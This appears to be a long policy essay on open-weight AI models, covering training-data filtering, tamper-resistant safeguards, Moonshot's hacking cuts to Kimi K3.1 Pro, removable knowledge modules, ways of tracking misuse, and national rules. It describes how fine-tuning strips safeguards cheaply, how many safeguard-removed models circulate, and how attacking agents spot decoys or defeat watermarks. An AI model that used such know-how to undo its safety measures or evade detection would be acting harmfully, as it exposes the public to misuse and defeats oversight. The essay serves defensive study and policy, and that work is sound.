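Leaving dangerous text out of a model's training data could prevent the model from learning information it might later reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several models from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

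The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then select which of the flagged documents to discard. The filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

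The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, they discarded everything the list had flagged, about 8% of documents, including plenty of harmless biology. For the last 50 billion, they filtered one model's data the same way, but for another model they restored some of the flagged documents that the classifier had approved.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless themselves but tend to go with dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format that presented each answer without the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

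Then the researchers attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this attack for the full 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection from one of those methods, but it taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

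The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is about $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The filter protected the model because that much training was not enough to replace what was missing, not because the attack was expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with more material and more computing power should expect to recover some of what was missing.

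A filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. An attacker could therefore connect the model to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could read the same papers without the model. That is true, but a novice may not know which papers matter or how to apply them. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a subject would also be worse at searching for information on it, as people are, though they knew of no direct test on large models. I expect this limit of filtering to matter more as models get better at reasoning from what they read.

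It is also unclear how widely filtering works. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science from the training data seems to have a lasting effect, while removing a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness, does not. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

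### Training a finished model to resist change

The alternative is to train the model as usual and then try to make its safeguards hard to undo. Some methods disrupt how the model internally processes dangerous text. Others simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to make those attacks less effective. Either would suit a developer who has already paid for a large model and can't afford to train it again.

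Safeguards have a poor record of surviving further training. Casper and colleagues report that it has consistently undone ordinary safety training and attempts to erase knowledge within dozens of steps. When people other than a method's inventors test it, even the best method lasts only several hundred steps. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but part of the difference comes from counting examples instead of steps. At 16 examples per step, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 500 steps is 8,000 examples. Methods that resist further training for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

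Several hundred training steps take an attacker little time or money. At the pace of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes on two chips. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure how hard it is to get suitable training data, which could be the bigger obstacle.

Altering a model the size of Kimi K3 costs much more than altering a smaller one. Tse and colleagues think the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to alter that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But if one of them posts an altered model, others can use it without doing that work themselves.

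The two defences work somewhat better together. O'Brien and colleagues found that a scrambling method stopped filtered models from using the abstracts they were given. No combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

A developer could instead keep part of the model, running some layers on its own computers and letting users run the rest. Attackers can rebuild small missing parts fairly easily, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much harder this gets with large models. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's cooperation is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Neither approach is really an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently.

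### How much hacking skill Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a near-frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights in November 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's hacking test. The model is given a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The programs include the core of Linux. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro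 and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which the cuts doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%. Extra attempts would help less than this because real tasks differ in difficulty, but they take little effort.

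There are two plausible reasons why the cuts did so little. The first is that they came late. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained from scratch.

The other reason is that hacking and programming are largely the same skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will handle an unexpected input, write code to test that prediction and correct its own mistakes, just as a programmer does when fixing a bug. Maier reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as this later training increased. Dangerous virology probably depends more on particular facts, which a filter can find and remove. We can't tell from Moonshot's numbers which reason matters more.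 To find out, someone would have to train a large model from scratch without security material, and I suspect it would still be quite good at hacking.

If attack and defence rely on the same skills, removing more of those skills from a model would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's investigators needed a capable open model to analyse the attack on their systems, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old, neglected software. Moonshot's test measures only attack skills, so it doesn't show what defenders lost.

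Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any existing model. It did not aim to make the model harmless. By its own count, the cuts also put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% and that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten.

An outside test makes the cuts look less effective. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. K3.1 Pro therefore stayed behind the best closed models, as Moonshot intended, but it still gave attackers a more capable model to download than they had before.

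According to TechInformed, British and American evaluators judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

### Removable modules

Filtering also withholds knowledge from people who have good reasons to want it. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, and training a separate model for every kind of customer would be far too expensive. In its July post on open weights, Anthropic cited its research with the technology company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

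For each sensitive subject, the method adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the training program reaches a virology paper, it switches on the virology module and mainly trains that module. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from about half of the sensitive batches. This makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module.

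Researchers built models with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gave 16 possible versions. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject, and it barely reduced general performance.

Modules worked better than filtering when data was badly labelled, as real data is. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how much ordinary training a model would need to predict text on a subject equally well. When they labelled only half the data, removed subjects scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where 1 means nothing was lost. A filter misses an unlabelled virology paper, so the whole model learns from it. With modules, much of what the model learns from that paper seems to end up in the virology module anyway.

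The evidence on tampering is thinner. The models resisted further training about as well as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Removal became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. The researchers also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

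Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking looks like the most obvious candidate for such an ability.

### What this means for the three views

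The results in biology best support the case for open release. If filtering works on large models as it did on small ones, a developer could publish a model that is much less useful for making biological weapons but just as good for most users. Supporters of open release can't offer the same reassurance about hacking.

Supporters of testing before release already want developers to attack their own open-weight models by fine-tuning them. The results on filtering suggest that evaluators should also give the fine-tuned model relevant papers. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one open-weight model near the frontier, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. Testing also has to start before the model is finished, because a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model has no easy way to remove it. A regulator could ask for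 the filtering plan before training begins, and afterwards for a comparison like Moonshot's between models trained with and without the filtering.

A licensing foundation would control the training data, so it could filter the data once for everyone who licenses it. A customer could still add the missing material back. Modules would suit a foundation even better, since it could give away a model without virology and license the complete model to approved laboratories. Roland and colleagues got similar results from a simpler arrangement, a filtered model with small add-ons trained separately for each subject, although the add-ons worked less well in combination. Any licensed laboratory could leak the dangerous part, so the foundation would do better to keep it on its own computers and let the laboratories use it there.

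## How misuse could be tracked at scale

Attackers can undo most safeguards in a model's weights, so limiting misuse after a release also requires a way to detect it. The maker of a closed model can look for misuse in the requests it receives.

Typically, a customer opens an account with an email address or a payment card. The service logs the account's requests and scores them with a classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise signs of abuse. Staff review the most suspicious accounts, including their other requests, and close any that break the rules. Some companies then publish their findings so that others can look for the same abuse.

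In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign on its service and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations at once, and AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But even a closed provider can see only the part of an attack that uses its own models. In February 2026, researchers discovered that attackers had combined OpenAI's models with Claude to break into Mexican government and water systems.

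When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no account to review or close, any log stays on the attacker's own disk, and no classifier runs unless the attacker installs one.

An attacker still has to get the model from somewhere, run it on some machine and use it against somebody. Other people can observe parts of each step.

### Hosting services and rented machines

A hosting service can track misuse in nearly all the ways a closed provider can, since customers send it their requests. This matters most for the largest models. Few criminals own the hardware to run Kimi K3, for example, and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

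A cloud company that only rents out machines sees less. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they send, but it does not normally see what customers ask a model. It could learn more by inspecting the machines, but many businesses rent them on the understanding that it won't.

Hosting services can also catch some attacks while they are under way. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian malware that generated its next commands with a language model during an attack, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount. If such malware relies on a hosted model, the service receives all its requests and can cut off its access.

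There seem to be no public figures on what share of open-model use passes through hosting services, or on how many of those services monitor that use. Some have a commercial reason not to. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, reports that Venice.ai sells access to models without safeguards and commissioned one of its own. 10a Labs found 77 software projects that used Venice's service or that model, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

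### Counting altered models on hubs

Model hubs keep public records of what people post. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face's record for each model includes the account that posted it, the date, the number of downloads and descriptive tags.

Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, made a quick count from these records by searching Hugging Face for two words that people use to label models without safeguards. He found about 7,000 models. Other researchers got different totals, mostly because they counted different things.

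In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards by tracing which models and datasets other models were built from. Their total includes base models, which never had safeguards to remove. One of these had more than 19 million downloads, so the total is a poor measure of how many people deliberately seek out altered models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and all lacked safeguards, which suggests that fewer than about 4% of the 11,598 were included by mistake.

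10a Labs counted 12,360 postings connected with removing safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets. That makes 3,471 the best available estimate of how many different altered models people had made, though it is rough because an AI classifier sorted the postings and nobody measured how often it was wrong. All of these totals are small compared with the more than two million public models that Hugging Face (2026) reports.

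The growth in altered models is clearer than their total number. Before November 2025, people posted about 89 original altered models a month. After a free tool made altering models much easier, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

Models are also easier to count than to remove. People made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, and taking down the original leaves those copies in place. One account that had posted 936 of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that a third of their models had spread to five other platforms, and that only 16.5% carried a flag on Hugging Face, which stepped in only after users complained. A hub could still track many of the compressed copies by watching a few accounts, since three accounts posted 52% of them.

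People also use models without safeguards for legitimate purposes, such as writing fiction or testing their own networks, so counting posted models doesn't measure misuse. To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for writing malware, and judged that the other 75% could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to these models. All of these counts would miss criminals who write their own tools or remove a model's safeguards and keep the result to themselves, as well as people who get a model without using a hub. NTIA notes, for example, that in 2023 the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a network for sharing files directly between users' computers.

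### Scanning the internet for model servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, it answers requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Anyone who scans the internet can then find it and see which models it has.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning for such machines and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries (The Hacker News, January 2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 36% of the machines were seen only once, while a lasting core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Almost half of the machines could do more than write text, such as run code or contact other services. At least 201 gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards.

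Estimates of the number of machines vary widely. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a search engine for connected devices that listed nearly 20,000 Ollama machines. A scan that lasts most of a year counts every machine that appears during that time, so it produces a much larger total than a search at one moment. The number of machines available to an attacker on a given day is closer to the smaller figure.

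Most of these machines belong to people who have left them open, perhaps by accident. Attackers can run requests on them for free while the owner pays for the electricity, and the traffic appears to come from the owner's home or office. A scan can help to warn owners and reduce the supply of free computing. However, finding the owner can be hard, because 16 to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, could not be matched to a type of network.

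Scanning doesn't reveal much about private misuse, because scanners can't detect anyone who leaves Ollama on its default setting. It reveals even less about misuse of frontier models. The most common model size on the machines SentinelLABS found was 8 to 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 is at least 200 times as large.

### Decoys that attract attackers

A decoy is a fake system with no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is worth checking. Researchers have built two kinds, which measure different things.

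Some decoys imitate a model server and record who tries to use it. Elzer and colleagues ran four fake Ollama servers from June to September 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, though a few visitors tried to take over the machine or exhaust its resources. A typical address made two or three requests, while one made more than 63,000. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its own fake servers between October 2025 and January 2026. These numbers show strong interest in other people's model servers, but they don't measure how many attackers there were, because they count every contact and a few busy programs dominate the totals.

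Other decoys imitate a target, such as a company server, and test whether the attacker is an AI agent. In an early trial of about three months, Reworr and Volkov (2024) recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. That trial predates the models used in the attacks of autumn 2026, so the share is probably much higher now.

Decoys can now also help identify the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) designed decoy services that draw out differences in how models behave. The researchers identified which of 15 models was driving an agent about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they picked out the agent's control software from four possibilities 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still contained useful clues.

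Decoys on many networks could help estimate how many attackers use open models and how many use resold access to closed ones. The British warning of November 2026 blamed both but did not estimate the number using each. The decoy figures would need careful correction, because a 10% error rate in identifying models can badly distort the counts for rare ones. In an invented example, one model drives 10 of 1,000 attacks. The decoys would correctly identify nine of those and mislabel 99 of the other 990. If those 99 errors were spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, about seven would be attributed to this model, which would then appear to be behind about 16 attacks instead of 10.

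The 90% figure comes from tests in which the correct model was always one of the 15 candidates. A heavily altered or new model would be harder to identify. Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed the warning signs, and 19% of the time when they did not. Even if a decoy correctly identifies a DeepSeek model, it does not reveal who the attacker was or whether the model was running on the attacker's computer or at a hosting service.

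### Victims, police and closed services

Victims notice harm wherever the model ran, so their reports are the only evidence that covers private machines as fully as other machines. But a victim of fraud usually sees only a convincing message, and many victims never report the crime. Police statistics rarely record whether a criminal used AI, let alone which model.

Investigators learn more when they get hold of the attacker's files. Pasquini and colleagues recount that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally left logs and settings where others could read them. Police who seize a computer can also look for model files on it. Such cases give reliable details about a few attackers, who may be more careless than the rest.

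Specialist organisations sometimes see patterns that don't appear in police figures. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. The charity has observed that offenders favour open image generators because they can use them offline, where hardly anyone can moderate what they do.

Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect mainly press reports. They are good for discovering new kinds of harm but poor for measuring how common each kind is, because journalists cover unusual cases and ignore repeats of a familiar fraud.

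Misuse of closed services is indirect evidence of how people misuse open models. If OpenAI and Anthropic both see criminals using their models for a new kind of fraud, other criminals are probably using open models for it too. But people who have been banned from closed services, or expect to be, have the most reason to switch to open models, so figures from closed services probably understate serious misuse of open ones.

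### Tracing text or a model to its source

So far, none of these methods shows which model wrote a suspicious message, but a watermark might. As a model writes, the software running it can slightly favour words from a secret list that changes from word to word. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the secret can count the favoured words.

Suppose that by chance half of the words in a text would be on the list. A 200-word message would then contain about 100 of them. If the watermark raises this to 130, the odds of seeing so many by chance are below one in 50,000, which is strong evidence. If somebody rewrites half of the message, the count falls to about 115, which would happen by chance in about one unmarked message in 50. That is far too often to accuse anyone. (These numbers are invented, but they show why short or edited texts are hard to trace.)

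With an open-weight model, an easier way to defeat this watermark is to switch it off. Casper and colleagues point out that users can do this because they control the software that picks the words. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove this kind of watermark by fine-tuning or editing the model.

Other marks identify the model instead of its text. A developer can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. An investigator who suspects that a website is secretly running the model can ask the question and check the answer. The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights, which an investigator can look for in a copy of the model.

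Casper and colleagues list common changes to a model that can make watermarks undetectable: compression, fine-tuning, blending models and deleting weights. This is a serious weakness because two-thirds of the postings 10a Labs counted were compressed copies. Some watermarks in the weights survive a lot of tampering, but an attacker can still defeat them by combining several kinds of change or by training a new model on the old one's outputs. Casper and colleagues report no error rates for these methods and say researchers have no standard way to compare how long the watermarks last.

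Researchers can test whether one model was derived from another even if neither carries an identifying mark. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so an altered model stays measurably close to its parent, while separately trained models do not resemble each other in this way. Researchers have built statistical tests for whether two models are related based on such differences, and have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. These tests could show that a model behind a criminal service began as a particular company's release, even if its seller had renamed it.

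Comparing two models takes little compute, but checking Hugging Face's two million models against just one possible parent takes two million comparisons. If the test wrongly reported a relationship once in a thousand times (a hypothetical rate), it would produce about 2,000 false matches. The tests are also less reliable for models that have several parents, models trained on another model's outputs, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden. Most of the tests need the weights, which investigators can't get from a private machine unless they seize it.

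Developers have shown little public interest in these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found that none mentioned marks or tests of origin as a safety measure.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a service that can see every request may struggle to find the harmful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send a billion requests a day to open-weight models and that one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

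Suppose a detector screens a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It finds 990 of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about a million. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If each flag took two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day.

A second detector that checked only the flagged requests could help. If it were as accurate as the first but made different mistakes, about 980 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, a question from a virologist or a security tester may look dangerous to both.

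Linking requests to accounts helps more. Suppose that the billion requests come from 50 million customers who send 20 each, and that the 1,000 harmful ones come from 20 attackers who send 50 each. The service reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a day. Nearly all of the attackers' requests raise a flag, so all 20 attackers reach that threshold. If false alarms are random, only about 56 innocent customers reach it too. Reviewers would have 76 accounts to check instead of a million requests. The real number of innocent customers would be higher, because customers like the virologist will set off the detector repeatedly. A service that doesn't link requests to accounts, perhaps to protect privacy, can't narrow its reviews this way.

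Now suppose that only 40% of use passes through services that check for misuse. If attackers use these services as often as everyone else, 400 harmful requests pass through them and the detector finds 396, which is just under 40% of the total. A perfect detector would find only four more. If attackers avoid these services, so that only 100 of their requests pass through, the detector finds 99 of them among about 400,000 false alarms, and the other 901 harmful requests go undetected.

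Checking a larger share of use therefore matters more than slightly improving the detector. Attackers choose where to run their models, so a fall in the number of harmful requests found may mean only that the attackers have moved elsewhere.

### The American advice of 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. President Biden had asked for the advice in an executive order on AI. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

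NTIA recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds and acting if the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits. For each danger, officials would choose in advance what to measure, what result should worry them and what they might then do. In a sample plan for weapons, officials would assess how much training someone would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard it would be to get the materials. If someone with a relevant master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

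The agency also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, because restrictions work best before an ability appears in a model that anyone can download. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some of the work has gone ahead anyway, some of it outside the US government. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 for hacking skill in July 2026, and AISI and Epoch AI measure how far open models trail closed ones. There is much less sign of progress in tracking how people use the models. In May 2026, nearly two years after NTIA's advice, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that policymakers still lacked an empirical basis for assessing the threat from AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They also described an American centre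 for sharing information about AI threats as only a proposal.

### Who could report what to whom

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single company or method will provide enough information to track cyberattacks by AI agents, since attackers spread their work across models and suppliers. They propose a standard format for alerts and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud companies and others would pool them. A similar exchange could cover other misuse of open-weight models, such as fraud.

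| Who reports | What they send | What they keep to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting services and closed providers | Abuse that staff have confirmed, with the model, the method and the attacker's internet addresses | Customers' conversations, unless a court orders disclosure |
| Cloud companies | Confirmed abuse by customers who rent machines | The contents of other customers' machines |
| Model hubs | Numbers of altered models and downloads, and digital fingerprints of files they have removed | The identities of people who downloaded a model |
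| Researchers who run scans and decoys | Estimates of which models attackers use, with error rates | The addresses of exposed machines, except to warn their owners |
| Police and companies that investigate attacks | Whether the attacker used AI, which model, and where it ran | Victims' identities |

The exchange would pass urgent alerts to organisations that could act on them. It would send only totals to a public body such as AISI, which would publish them. Police who wanted information about a particular person would have to ask the service that held it, using their ordinary legal powers. This separation would make it harder for a government to use the system to watch its citizens.

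The services would need limits too. They could scan requests automatically, let staff read only those from accounts with repeated flags, and delete the remaining logs after a month. Customers whose accounts are closed should be able to appeal, because some will be innocent. Outside auditors could check the error rates and whether services delete the logs.

The system should not try to monitor private machines. Compulsory monitoring would end the confidentiality that leads hospitals to run their own models, and attackers could remove the monitoring software.

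A shared format would make it possible to estimate how much misuse goes undetected, with the same method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hosting services detect 200 attack campaigns in a year, decoys detect 100, and 20 campaigns appear on both lists. The services have detected a fifth of the campaigns that the decoys caught. If the decoys catch a fair sample, the services have probably detected about a fifth of all campaigns, which puts the total at about 1,000. This estimate includes attackers who run models privately, as long as the decoys catch them as often as other attackers. If private attackers are better at avoiding decoys, the true total is higher.

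The exchange works only if it can match reports that describe the same campaign, which is the best reason for police, hosting services and researchers to record the same details. Adding a few standard questions to police and incident forms would be the cheapest first step. The answers would also give governments some of the evidence of actual harm that supporters of open release want to see before any restrictions.

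The hardest part is getting hosting services to participate. Checking requests costs money, and a service that refuses to check can attract customers whom others turn away. Large hosting services may join voluntarily to protect their reputations, but Venice.ai advertises its lack of restrictions. Governments might have to require reporting, and their rules would be harder to enforce on services abroad.

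### What a licensing foundation could add

A licensing foundation would know who is licensed to hold its weights. Its contracts could require licensees that run the model for others to check for abuse and report it in the exchange's format. In the example above, this requirement would raise the share of use that somebody checks, at least for the foundation's own model.

The foundation could also give each licensee a slightly different copy, with its own secret question and answer or its own pattern in the weights. If a copy appeared on a hub, the foundation could test it to find out whose it was. Knowing this, licensees might guard the weights more carefully. A foundation that gave its weights to everybody could put the same mark in every copy, but the mark would not show who had passed the model on.

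Watermarks unique to each licensee's copy would face the same attacks as other watermarks. Two dishonest licensees could compare their copies to find where they differ, or average the weights to weaken both marks. A mark that survives identifies the licensee whose copy leaked, but not whether an employee sold the file or a hacker stole it.

It also would not show who is using the leaked copy. Those people have signed no contract, send no reports and can run the model on their own machines. The foundation could ask hubs to remove the file and hosting services to refuse it, using descent tests to recognise altered versions. To track misuse by anyone running a copy they had already downloaded, the foundation would have to rely on decoys, police and victims, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3.

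## Whether one country's rules change what is available

The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and people worldwide have copies of them. If another country restricts these models, it might reduce misuse, or it might only take them away from businesses and researchers who obey the law.

Raschka's index gives a rough idea of how much one country can change what attackers can download. The best open model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would have been available even if American developers had published nothing. American limits on American open models therefore change the best available download only when an American company is about to overtake the Chinese ones. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the best download would have been Amazon's Ergo, assuming no third country had a better model. Closed models reached Ergo's score 84 days before they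 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so even a complete Chinese halt would have set attackers back by only about three months.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including as a download, wherever the developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to document them for regulators and companies that build on them. The Act exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this requirement, though their developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The licence has to let people use, change and pass on the model. Kimi K3's licence may not qualify, because it requires larger companies to sign a separate agreement.

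The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each weight used. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

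A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models after release, and so focuses on safeguards and documentation before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall order could end official downloads in Europe but would not delete copies people already have.

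Some critics think open developers should get no general exemption. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would exempt only non-profit scientific research, and only if the researchers forbid commercial use and give access to verified researchers. A licensing foundation would not qualify, because it exists to supply commercial developers.

In the United States, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, in June 2026, and his administration now runs a voluntary safety review of new models. The administration had not published the review's framework by October, so it was unclear which models the review covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy considers the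 review voluntary in name only, since the government could impose export controls on a company that refuses to take part.

In July, American officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchasing, security warnings and regulatory pressure. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. No general ban appears to have followed, and in August Z.ai posted GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, an American company's site. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but the defence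 he recommended was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can comply fully and still publish weights that help a hacker in another country. The Chinese authorities' AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks, but it is non-binding guidance.

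### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what people may send across a border. American controls can cover services and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The table lists the main candidate chokepoints.

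| Point of control | What a government can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Refuse permission to sell them abroad | Smuggling, and chips made elsewhere |
| Rented computing | Make data centres identify their customers | False identities, and data centres that do without American chips |
| Closed models and unpublished weights | Require a licence before foreigners get access | The maker has to know who its users are |
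| Published weights | Order hubs and hosting services at home to drop the model | Copies and services in other countries |

A control on a closed model can cut off every user, as happened in June. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. No order to Moonshot could turn off downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

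American officials recognised this limit early. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of certain closed models' weights. Gomes points out that the rule excluded published weights. American export law generally does not cover technology that is already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

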